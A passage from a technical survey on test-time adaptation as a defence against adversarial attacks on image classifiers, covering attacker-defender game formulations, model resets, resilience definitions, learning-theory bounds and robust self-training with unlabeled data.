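where $N(U)$ contains every batch that the attacker could make from $U$ within the budget, and $L$ is the loss. For a static model, $\Gamma$ simply returns $F$, and the formula describes an ordinary attack. For an adapting model, $U'$ appears twice, because the perturbed batch is both the test and the material from which the defender learns. Any change to the perturbations also changes the model that they have to fool.

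The defender moves last. How much this helps depends on how hard the defender's reply is to predict, because the attacker knows the defender's rule and can simulate the reply before sending anything.

The referee scores only the current batch, so the one-round game does not count any damage an update does to predictions on later inputs. In this game, the defender adapts before answering, whereas Tent answers first and then takes its gradient step.

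### Many rounds

Repeating the game raises questions that one round does not, and Chen and colleagues found that earlier work had often left the answers unclear. Defences differ, for example, in how many inputs they take at once and whether they keep the updated model. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), from 2020, takes one input at a time. It finds the most similar examples in a stored set of labelled training images and their perturbed versions, trains on those, and keeps the updated model for the next input. DENT, a 2021 defence built on Tent, takes a batch of inputs, minimises entropy, and returns to the original model before the next batch.

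A batch gives the defender more information than a single input, including the statistics that batch normalisation needs, but it also lets one person's input affect the answer to another's. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) considers both an attacker who controls a single image in the batch and one who controls all of them. The second attacker has much more influence over the update, but the first is probably more common in a busy public service.

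If the defender resets the model after each round, every round is the same game, and an attacker who wins once can use the same method again. A defender who instead carries updates forward can build on what the model learns, but the model's mistakes can accumulate too.

A defender that carries state forward between batches has intermediate states, meaning the updated models and any stored inputs. Chen and colleagues call the game "state leaking" if the attacker can see these states. Keeping them hidden favours the defender. A defender that resets has no such states to hide, because it starts every batch from the original model, which the game assumes the attacker knows.

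Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that hidden states are the realistic assumption for a cloud service. Their attacker knows the initial weights, perhaps because the service started from a public model, but can't see the current weights or other users' inputs. Many standard attacks send a model hundreds of slightly different queries to find out how its answers change, which is harder here because each query also updates the model. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumes the attacker knows even less. This attacker doesn't know the architecture and can't tell how many updates other users have already caused.

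Hiding the state protects the defender only partially. Su and colleagues' attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the service's answers and computes perturbations on the substitute. At the other extreme, Koziak and Guo study an attacker who prepares every perturbation in advance on a different model and never responds to the updates.

In the naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass batches on in the order they arrive, whereas in the adversarially ordered game the attacker can collect many inputs first and then choose their order. Chen and colleagues tried the latter on DENT by collecting up to 256 images, perturbing them and sorting them by label. DENT handled 128 images at a time, so with ten equally common classes, each batch would contain only about five classes. Sorting left DENT less robust than the underlying static models, presumably because its objective rewards predictions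 that are spread evenly over all the classes within each batch. An attacker needs control over most of the stream to do this, because other users' inputs would break up the order.

Many adaptation rules involve random choices, such as the initial weights or the starting points for adversarial training. If the defender makes these choices after the attacker has sent the batch, the attacker cannot know them, so a perturbation that defeats the model from one simulated adaptation may fail against the real model. The attacker can still simulate many adaptations and look for a perturbation that defeats most of the resulting models. This private randomness therefore helps only to the extent that the possible models have different weaknesses.

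Randomness can also help the attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who needs only one success and may resubmit the same input. If a randomised classifier gets an input right with probability $p$ each time, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.9$ and ten attempts, that is 35%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker.

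Goodfellow's attacker instead wants the classifier to get nearly every submission wrong. A deterministic classifier is the worst choice against this attacker, because an input that fools it once will fool it every time, while a randomised classifier would get some of the repeats right. But he showed that randomness drawn from a fixed distribution is not enough. If the classifier usually prefers a wrong class for even one input, the attacker can repeat that input and cause errors at least half the time. This result was part of his case for models that learn from the inputs they receive.

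Lucas and colleagues also question whether randomness makes defences more robust. They fixed the random noise in three published defences, which made little difference in two of them. In the third, which adds noise to each image and then removes it with a generative model, robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between just two noise patterns brought it back to 83%, although an attack designed for both patterns might have succeeded more often.

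### Four batches, with and without a reset

The one-number classifier from the previous section shows how resetting and carrying forward differ. It answers $+1$ when $4x + b$ is positive, and $b$ starts at 0. The attacker's budget is 0.3. Each batch contains one input, to keep the arithmetic short. For each batch, the defender takes one adversarial training step with the pseudo-label, as before, and then answers.

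| Batch | True label | Clean input → received input | Resetting: $b$ before → after, answer | Carrying forward: $b$ before → after, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+1$ | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.69, right | 0 → 0.69, right |
| 2 | $+1$ | 0.15 → −0.15 | 0 → −0.65, wrong | 0.69 → 1.44, right |
| 3 | $-1$ | −0.3, unaltered | 0 → −0.50, right | 1.44 → 2.16, wrong |
| 4 | $-1$ | −0.5, unaltered | 0 → −0.31, right | 2.16 → 2.90, wrong |

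Batch 1 is the failed attack from the previous section, so the update from it is useful. The defender that carries updates forward keeps this one, which is just enough to defeat the attack in batch 2. That attack succeeds against the defender that resets, because it has discarded the update.

By batch 3, though, the boundary has moved so far that the carried-forward model misclassifies an unaltered input. It then uses the wrong prediction as the label, which moves the boundary further. After batch 4 the boundary is at $-0.73$, and the model is moving toward predicting $+1$ for every input. The resetting defender classifies both unaltered inputs correctly.

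The resetting defender gives the same answers as a static model. With a single input, a step towards the model's own prediction can only reinforce that prediction, so in this classifier an update can change an answer only if the defender keeps it. Real defences that reset must get their benefit from another source, such as stored training examples or the other inputs in the batch.

The stream in the table is also sorted by label. If we swap batches 2 and 3, the update on the $-1$ input nearly cancels the one before it, and the carrying-forward defender gets three answers right instead of two. The order doesn't affect the resetting defender.

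### Errors and knowledge over long streams

Experiments with natural corruptions show both sides of this trade-off on real networks. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tests ETA, an entropy-based method that lacks the safeguards of the related method EATA, on long streams of photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually fades into another. The table gives ETA's accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty.

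| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ETA, never reset | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA, fully reset at fixed intervals | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ETA, partly reset when collapse threatens | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |

On the hard stream, the model that was never reset did worse than if it had never adapted, because it came to assign every image to one of a few classes. Full resets prevented this but also erased useful learning. Lim and colleagues' method tracks how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its recent average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where Lim and colleagues expect the damage to begin, and then tries to recover important parameters that the reset erased.

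Another test repeated the same four corruptions twenty times. A method that carried its updates forward while continually mixing in the original weights improved from 35.32% on the first visit to 38.02% on the last. Performance barely improved with full resets, from 35.60% to 35.75%, but rose from 35.66% to 42.96% with the partial resets.

Carrying the adapted model forward does not always end in collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that none of three methods steadily lost accuracy over a stream of 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise even rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when that noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. But this stream was much shorter than those of Lim and colleagues, who tracked accuracy over as many as 110,000 batches.

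None of these streams contained attacks. A collapse that takes thousands of batches of bad weather could take far fewer if an attacker chose the inputs to cause it. Resets are also harder to time in deployment than in many experiments. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) describes a standard test protocol that resets the model whenever the type of corruption changes. The researcher running the test knows when that happens, but a defender in deployment isn't told when an attacker switches methods.

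### Constraints that offline training lacks

Before deployment, developers can spend days training a model, go through the data many times and check the result. A defender who learns from the stream of test data can do little of this.

The defender's most obvious limit is time. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, define the online setting as one where the system must answer each input before it sees the next. Croce and colleagues measured nine defences that adapt at test time and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long per prediction as the static models they were built on. New inputs may also arrive while a defence is still adapting. In the tests of *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), inputs arrive at a constant speed, and a method that works at half that speed adapts to only every other one.

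Sreeram and colleagues calculate how accurate an adaptive method must be to beat a static model when late answers are worthless. If the method answers a share $\alpha$ of the batches in time and a static model with accuracy $a_0$ answers all of them, the method gets more right overall only if its accuracy on the batches it answers is above $a_0/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it must be more than twice as accurate, which is impossible if the static model is already right more than half the time. Adaptation can still help where the static model does very badly. Even there, rankings made without time limits were a poor guide, since the method that won most often without them lost 211 of 240 comparisons with them.

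The defender also has little data. In Lim and colleagues' setting, as in most work on test-time adaptation, the defender cannot access the original training data or return to an input after processing it. When an attack is new, the defender may have seen only a few examples of it. Waiting for more would make training easier, but the attack would keep working in the meantime.

People could label some of the inputs, as Dai and colleagues suggest. Huzaifa and colleagues tested this under natural shifts with a method that requested one label from at most half of the batches, which is less than 1% of the stream at 64 images per batch. On one image collection, its error rate was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used a label from every batch. But their method requests labels when many predictions in a batch are confident, and an attacker could influence that confidence.

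During a period without attacks, an objective such as entropy minimisation does not reward robustness, so updates that improve accuracy on clean inputs may undo some of the adversarial training. Accuracy on the stream would not reveal the loss until an attack came. Dai and colleagues point out that an attacker could wait for this to happen, and that a model could also lose its robustness to an old attack while learning to resist a new one. They infer this from how networks forget earlier tasks in other kinds of continual learning and do not measure it. *AcTTA* (2026) describes the related loss of a model's original abilities as a structural weakness of existing test-time methods, especially when the defender has no training data and no way to restore the earlier behaviour. Resetting to the original model avoids the problem but discards everything learned since.

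### Adversarial resilience

Dai and colleagues' definition of adversarial resilience sets a standard for a defence over its whole deployment. Let $K$ be the set of attack types that the attacker knows, such as small colour changes or slight rotations. It can grow but never shrink. At time $t'$ the attacker discovers a new type, and the set grows from $K_{\text{old}}$ to $K_{\text{new}}$. Write $M_t$ for the model in use at time $t$ and $L(M, K)$ for its error under the attacks in $K$. A resilient defence meets four conditions:

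- **It resists earlier attacks:** $L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{old}}) \le \delta_k$.
- **It has some resistance to the new attack before learning about it:** $L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \delta_u$, where $\delta_u$ is at least as large as $\delta_k$.
- **It recovers quickly:** $L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \delta_k$, where $\Delta t$ is a short time.
- **It stays accurate on clean inputs:** the clean error of $M_t$ is at most $\delta_c$ at every time $t$.

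The application determines the thresholds. A defender might accept 40% error under familiar attacks and 70% under a new one, as long as the error falls back to 40% within a day. The defender must also choose how to combine attack types in $L$. Dai and colleagues consider the worst case more realistic than the average for security, because an attacker will keep using whichever type works best.

Robustness usually means resilience to a fixed set of attacks at a single moment. A static model may be robust in this sense and still fail the recovery condition the first time a new attack pushes its error above $\delta_k$, because it cannot bring the error back down. A model that carries its updates forward can recover, but each update may reduce its clean accuracy and its resistance to earlier attacks. A model that resets protects both, but it has to relearn the new attack from every batch.

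The recovery condition also covers every input the new attack could produce, including those the defender has never seen. Memorising a misclassified image and correcting the answer would stop Goodfellow's repeated submissions, but it would not make the model resilient.

The definition allows the defender to use the original training data and all earlier attacked inputs, which is more than most test-time methods have. It does not fix how many examples of the new attack must arrive within $\Delta t$, so a requirement that is easy to meet on a busy stream could be impossible on a quiet one. It also implies a limit on how quickly new attack types can appear, because if a second arrives before the model has recovered from the first, the first already counts as an earlier attack and the defence fails. Dai and colleagues leave open what assumptions about the attacker are needed to make resilience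 achievable. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies continual adaptive robustness, their easier version of the problem.

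## What theory says about access to unlabeled test inputs

In the one-round game, the attacker commits to a perturbed batch before the defender chooses the model that will classify it. With a static model, the defender moves first, so the attacker can study the finished model before choosing perturbations. A standard argument from game theory shows that moving last never hurts the defender, but it assumes the defender knows the labels. Several theorems don't require test labels but rely on other assumptions, few of which hold for deep networks.

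### The advantage of moving last

Suppose the defender has two models, and the attacker has two ways to perturb a batch. The table gives the share of the batch that each model misclassifies.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 20% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker answers A with attack 2 and B with attack 1. The defender therefore does best to choose B, which gives an error of 50%. If the attacker commits first, the defender answers attack 1 with A and attack 2 with B, so the attacker can cause an error of at most 20%. The first game is called minimax, because the defender minimises a maximum, and the second is called maximin.

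The same holds for any number of models and attacks. Let $L(F, U')$ be the error of model $F$ on the perturbed batch $U'$. For every $F$ and every $U'$,

$$\min_{F'} L(F', U') \;\le\; L(F, U') \;\le\; \max_{U''} L(F, U'')$$

The left end depends only on the batch and the right end only on the model. The inequality between them therefore still holds for the batch with the largest left end and the model with the smallest right end:

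$$\max_{U'} \min_{F} L(F, U') \;\le\; \min_{F} \max_{U'} L(F, U')$$

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) apply this inequality to adversarial robustness. They add that an adapting defender can choose a new model for each batch instead of using one static model for all of them, which can only widen the gap.

A static defender can close part of the gap by choosing at random. If the defender in the example uses A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, and the attacker cannot see which one was chosen, the expected error is 35% under either attack. A defender that sees the attack before choosing lowers the error by another 15 percentage points.

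### The unknown labels in the loss

The defender in the example could read the table of error rates, but computing them requires the true labels. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which studies both orders of play, calls it "not very realistic" for the defender to know the attack and uses that case only as a lower bound on the error.

Chen and colleagues prove that this lower bound is zero for two-class problems and model classes of unlimited capacity, because some model in the class labels the whole batch correctly no matter how the attacker perturbs it. They acknowledge that this result gives no insight into whether a good defence exists, because a real defence has only unlabeled inputs, which don't identify the correct model.

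In the one-number example, the received input $-0.2$ could belong to either class. A perfect reply exists in each case, so the maximin error is zero. But the defender sees the same number either way, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong in one of the cases.

What the defender really chooses is a rule $\Gamma$ that turns a received batch into a model, without seeing the labels $Y$. If the maximum runs over all the batches and labels that could occur, the error of the best rule lies between the two games:

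$$\max_{U', Y} \min_F L(F, U', Y) \;\le\; \min_\Gamma \max_{U', Y} L(\Gamma(U'), U', Y) \;\le\; \min_F \max_{U', Y} L(F, U', Y)$$

The second inequality holds because a rule can ignore the batch and always return the same model. In the example of $-0.2$, the left term is 0 and the other two are 1, so the defender gains nothing by moving last. To prove that test inputs help, one has to find conditions under which the middle term is smaller than the right one.

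Chen and colleagues present such a case. The inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and there are so few labelled examples that any static model misclassifies nearly half of the attacked inputs. Their adapting learner trains a rough linear classifier on some of the examples and holds back the rest. When an input arrives, the learner builds two variants of the classifier, one that labels the input $+1$ by a wide margin and one that labels it $-1$. It tests both on the held-back examples and keeps the better one. According to the theorem, the variant it keeps labels the input correctly with high probability.

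The proof treats the held-back examples as independent of the received input, but in the game that Chen and colleagues define, the attacker knows the whole training set and can choose the perturbation accordingly. Montasser and colleagues also observe that if a rule needs only one test input, running it separately on every possible input produces an ordinary static model with the same robust error. The two halves of the theorem therefore cannot both hold against the same attacker. The theorem's advantage seems to come from hiding data from the attacker. A real advantage from seeing test inputs would have to come from seeing many of them together.

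### A guarantee for whole batches

Montasser and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Their learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabeled test inputs, which have been perturbed by an attacker who knows the data, the test labels and the learner. The learner searches for a classifier that is correct throughout the ball around each training example and gives a single answer throughout the ball around each perturbed test input.

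The bound depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Moving a single boundary along a line, as in the one-number classifier, gives $d = 1$. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under perturbations of up to $2\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's error on the attacked batch is at most

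$$\frac{d \log_2 (2n) + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{n}$$

for every perturbation within $\epsilon$. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 1.5%.

The proof is short.

1. As explained earlier, the learner gives a received input $z$ and its unseen clean original $x$ the same label. Every mistake on $z$ is therefore also a mistake on $x$, so it is enough to count mistakes on clean inputs.
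2. The training inputs and the clean test inputs come from the same source. Drawing $2n$ inputs and splitting them at random into two halves would produce the same kind of data.
3. Take one fixed labelling of the $2n$ inputs that is wrong on $s$ of them. The chance that all $s$ mistakes fall in the test half, where the learner cannot notice them, is at most $2^{-s}$.
4. The class can produce at most about $(2n)^d$ different labellings of $2n$ inputs. The chance that any of them is right on the training half and wrong on more than a share $\eta$ of the test half is therefore at most $(2n)^d \, 2^{-\eta n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the bound.

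The test inputs matter only in step 1, when the learner uses them to identify the points where its answers must be consistent. The attacker can no longer change these inputs, so the learner needs robustness only at those points, while a static model needs it at every point an attacker might choose.

In the comparison in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the best general bound for static models grows with $2^d$ instead of $d$. At $d = 30$, that is a factor of more than a billion instead of 30. Montasser and colleagues add that the known static algorithm is too complex to implement. But both bounds are upper limits, so a better static learner might still narrow the gap.

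The static bound also has a weaker requirement, because it needs a robust classifier only at $\epsilon$. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, the two classes are 0.8 apart, and $\epsilon = 0.3$. A good static model exists, because a boundary in the middle of the gap resists every perturbation of up to 0.3. But the condition for the 1.5% guarantee fails, because no boundary resists all perturbations of up to 0.6.

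The guarantee also covers only the average error over a batch. An error of 1.5% on 10,000 inputs allows 150 mistakes, and an attacker who targets a single image may be able to make it one of them. For the same reason, the result does not carry over to static models. If a developer filled the batch with training images and added each new input as it came, the attacker would aim at that one input, whereas the theorem relies on the attacker having to commit to perturbations of the whole batch.

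Deep networks do not meet several of the theorem's conditions:

- **Small VC dimension.** A large network can typically fit arbitrary labels on its entire training set, which suggests that $d$ is at least $n$ and the bound is above 100%. Montasser and colleagues also prove a version with a smaller quantity, which counts only labellings that stay constant across whole balls, but this is hard to compute for a network.
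- **No errors at $2\epsilon$.** No known CIFAR-10 network comes close to this at 8/255, let alone at 16/255. A second version of the theorem allows errors, but its bound is twice the lowest possible error at $2\epsilon$, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. The best static network mentioned earlier has a robust error of 28.93% at 8/255. If the lowest possible error at 16/255 were no better than that, the bound would be at least 58%.
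- **An exact search.** The learner must verify that an answer stays the same throughout a ball, whereas PGD can only fail to find a counterexample.
- **A large batch from the training distribution.** With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the theorem calls for 50,000 test images at once, and their clean originals must not differ systematically from the training images.

Based on the theorem, Montasser and colleagues nevertheless suggest that practitioners run adversarial training on the labeled training images and the unlabeled test images together.

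More recent work drops the condition that both sets come from the same source. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from methods that train on labeled images of one kind and unlabeled images of another. Adding adversarial training or TRADES to these methods improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy by more than 15%. The paper's method, DART, was more robust in the experiments and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. These results are encouraging for natural shifts, but they do not extend the theorem to attacked batches from a new source.

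### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, remove the perturbation budget. The attacker may replace any test input with anything, but the learner may abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that without a budget, the learner needs both the option to abstain and the unlabeled test inputs. It cannot know the labels of inputs unlike any in its training data, so it must be able to abstain. If it decides when to abstain before seeing the test inputs, it will still answer some inputs wrongly, and an attacker who finds one can repeat it, as in Goodfellow's attack.

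The paper measures two kinds of failure. Let $x_i$ be the clean test inputs, $z_i$ the inputs that arrive, $h$ the classifier, $f$ the correct labelling and $S$ the set of inputs on which the learner is willing to answer. Then

$$\mathrm{err} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : z_i \in S \text{ and } h(z_i) \ne f(z_i)\}, \qquad \mathrm{rej} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : x_i \notin S\}$$

The first is the share of received inputs that the learner answers wrongly. The second is the share of *clean* inputs on which it would abstain. No useful limit on abstentions over the received inputs is possible, because an attacker could send only nonsense, and the learner would be right to abstain on all of it. But if the attacker alters 40% of a batch and $\mathrm{rej}$ is 2%, the learner abstains on at most 42% of the batch, including unaltered inputs that make up at most 2% of the batch.

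Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the class for another classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a chosen share of the test inputs.
3. If it finds one, it abstains from then on wherever $c$ and $h$ disagree, and repeats step 2 with the remaining test inputs.
4. When no such $c$ is left, it answers the remaining inputs with $h$.

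Suppose the class consists of classifiers that output $+1$ inside one interval on a line and $-1$ elsewhere, and all 10,000 training inputs have the label $-1$. The classifier $h$ outputs $-1$ everywhere. Then 500 test inputs arrive in the narrow gap between two neighbouring training inputs. A classifier that outputs $+1$ only in that gap fits the training data as well as $h$ does but disagrees with $h$ on all 500 test inputs, so Rejectron abstains on them. Each of the 500 might look normal by itself, but a cluster of this size is suspicious, and it can be seen only by looking at the test batch.

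This procedure does not need the missing label because it considers every labelling that the training data allow. The correct labelling $f$ belongs to the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on too many accepted inputs, $f$ would be a suitable $c$ and the search would have continued. The algorithm also never abstains on a training input, so it rarely abstains on clean test inputs from the same source.

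With $n$ training and $n$ test inputs, both $\mathrm{err}$ and $\mathrm{rej}$ are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2 (1/\delta)}{n}$$

whatever the attacker sends. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this is 17%, and reaching 1.5% would take about two million inputs of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable in general, and that a surplus of training data cannot make up for a shortage of test inputs, or the reverse.

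An attacker can still benefit from the abstentions. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that the learner may abstain on most attacked inputs. Abstaining that often is acceptable for an image filter that passes doubtful pictures to a human moderator, but less so for a car that has to read a road sign.

The theorem has the same conditions on VC dimension and batch size, and it also requires the class to contain a classifier that is correct on every input the attacker might send. If the best classifier in the class errs on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can in general keep errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% up to a constant factor when $\eta = 1\%$. Step 2 requires an exact search through the class, but neural network training finds only approximate solutions. Goldwasser and colleagues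 reported good results on handwritten letters with a simplified version of the algorithm, which mostly abstained on attacked letters and on capitals absent from the training set. However, later attacks on a deep-learning version succeeded.

### Combining abstention with a perturbation budget

Palumbo and colleagues again limit how much the attacker can change an input, and they still allow abstention. In their setting, abstaining counts as an error only if the input is unaltered. They use the converse of Tramèr's construction to build a detector from a classifier $h$. The detector abstains if $h$ gives a different answer on any input within $\epsilon/3$ of the received one.

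In the example with clean input 0.1, received input $-0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the point one third of the way from the clean input to the received one is 0. Suppose that $h$ is correct at 0 and gives the same label everywhere from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. The detector accepts $-0.2$ only if $h$ also gives a single label from $-0.3$ to $-0.1$. Both intervals contain $-0.1$, so their labels match and the accepted label is correct. If the decision boundary lies between 0 and $-0.2$, the detector abstains, which does not count as an error because the attacker altered the input.

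So $h$ needs to be robust only at radius $\epsilon/3$, and the doubling from the earlier theorem gives $2\epsilon/3$. In the table, $d$ is again the VC dimension.

| What the defender can do | Radius at which an error-free classifier must exist | Bound on the error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a static model | $\epsilon$ | $2^d \log n \,/\, n$ |
| See the test inputs | $2\epsilon$ | $d \log n \,/\, n$ |
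| See the test inputs and abstain, with budget $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon/3$, and the search must succeed | $d \log n \,/\, n$ |
| See the test inputs and abstain, with no budget | Unlimited | $\sqrt{d \log n \,/\, n}$ |

For the same data, the combination could therefore tolerate perturbations three times as large as test inputs alone allow. But the defender does not know where the intermediate point is, so the learner must require robustness at every point where it could be. This amounts to requiring a single answer throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the received input. Montasser and colleagues already imposed that requirement on the test inputs. A suitable classifier exists for the true intermediate points, but there may be none that meets the stricter requirement, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open when the search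 succeeds. For deep networks, the VC dimension and the exact search are again obstacles, and checking a whole ball before each answer is too slow.

Their experiments use a faster method inspired by the theorem but not covered by it. They tested it with AutoAttack, an attack designed for adapting models, and a new attack aimed at classifiers that abstain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method reached 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best static model they cite. The comparison favours the new method because abstaining on an attacked image counts as a success, while a static model must classify it correctly. Static models have since reached at least 71.07%. The result suggests that combining access to test inputs with abstention can work in practice, but it does not show how much each contributes.

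### Learning the label after each successful attack

The other 2021 paper by Montasser and colleagues addresses a defender who does not know what kinds of perturbation the attacker can make. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the attacker knows the current model. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the perturbed input, can obtain its true label, and may update the model. The defender aims to limit the total number of successful attacks.

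To see what the label contributes, suppose the defender has 1,000 candidate classifiers, one of which is right on everything that will arrive, and answers by majority vote. Each successful attack means the majority was wrong, so the revealed label eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. After nine successful attacks, only the right one can be left. This holds for any stream length and any perturbations, without abstentions or a doubled radius. A defender who used the majority's answers as pseudo-labels would instead eliminate the right classifier at the first successful attack, because it would be in the minority.

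For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces the logarithm. It is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make when it learns the true label after each prediction. Montasser and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of successful attacks in terms of this dimension, but the upper bound can be exponentially larger than the lower bound.

The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for a class as simple as the one-number classifier, because the boundary can lie anywhere on a line and an attacker can keep choosing inputs from the part of the line where it could still be. A network stored in a computer has finitely many settings, but with a million 32-bit parameters, the halving argument still allows up to 32 million successful attacks. The argument also assumes that one setting is right on every attacked input and that the defender can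 keep track of all the others.

The defender must also find out which attacks succeeded. Montasser and colleagues have in mind services that can recognise attacks in hindsight and update a cloud-hosted model. An email provider, for example, learns of some missed spam when users report it. The human labelling that Dai and colleagues suggest would supply the same information. In this setting, people would need to label only the successful attacks, provided that someone notices them.

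## Experiments that replace the missing label

In 2019 two groups showed that unlabeled images can make a classifier much more robust. Both groups trained before deployment, using a labeled training set and extra unlabeled images that no attacker had altered. Later work has tried to do without some of these advantages.

### Extra unlabeled images before deployment

A few thousand labels are often enough to train a classifier that is accurate but not robust. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used such a classifier to label images for training a second one. They called this procedure robust self-training.

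1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attacks.
2. Use it to give each unlabeled image $\tilde{x}_i$ a pseudo-label $\tilde{y}_i$.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a robust loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{i} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the TRADES loss and $w$ is the weight given to the unlabeled images. The first classifier doesn't need to be robust because it labels only clean images.

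For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier on the ten classes plus "none of these" and kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten. Adding these images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Under AutoAttack, which came out a year later, the robust accuracy was 59.53%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the robust loss in step 3 is essential.

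They also trained a version on random noise instead of attacks. A statistical method called randomized smoothing can then certify that no perturbation of a given size changes the model's answer. The share of test images certified correct at a perturbation size of 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. This gain cannot be the result of a weak attack, because the certification does not depend on any attack.

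To measure how much the missing labels matter, Carmon and colleagues used a collection of house-number photographs with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones, all labelled. Robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 was 75.3% with the core images alone. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, nearly as high as the 86.4% reached with their true labels.

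A DeepMind team reached a similar result independently in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, with a method called unsupervised adversarial training. One version uses pseudo-labels much as Carmon and colleagues do. The other needs no labels for the extra images and penalises changes in the model's own prediction:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x')\big)$$

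Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current parameters that the gradient step treats as constant. In both versions the model also trains on labelled images, which prevents the collapse to a constant output.

In the team's experiment with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, adding 32,000 unlabeled images and combining the two versions raised robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack from 32.5% to 54.1%. Accuracy was 55.5% when all the images had labels. Using the model's own predictions worked less well than using pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10, but still added 12.9 points.

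The team's larger experiment was less impressive. With all the CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 extra web images, robust accuracy under a stronger attack rose from 52.58% to 56.30%, but the new network was also about three times as deep. A network of the original depth reached only 53.35%. With 500,000 web images, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, which the team blamed on pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had gained from the same number of images, possibly because their filter could reject such pictures.

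The quality of the extra images therefore matters, and training also needs some true labels, though a small number can be enough. Carmon and colleagues needed only 8,000 labels and 500,000 unlabeled images to beat ordinary adversarial training on all 50,000 labeled images. A defender who has kept the training data could provide the labels at deployment, but clean images are harder to get when attackers supply some of the inputs.

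### The cost of wrong pseudo-labels

Why do wrong pseudo-labels do so little harm in these experiments? Carmon and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the inputs form two clouds, one centred on a vector $\mu$ for class $+1$ and the other on $-\mu$ for class $-1$. A linear classifier learns by averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label. If a share $q$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is roughly

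$$(1-2q)\,\mu + \text{noise}$$

and the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With $q = 0.3$ the average is only $0.4\mu$, but it still points in the right direction, and only the direction matters to a linear classifier. More unlabeled inputs can therefore compensate for wrong pseudo-labels as long as $q$ is below one half. Above one half the average points the wrong way, and more inputs make the classifier more reliably wrong.

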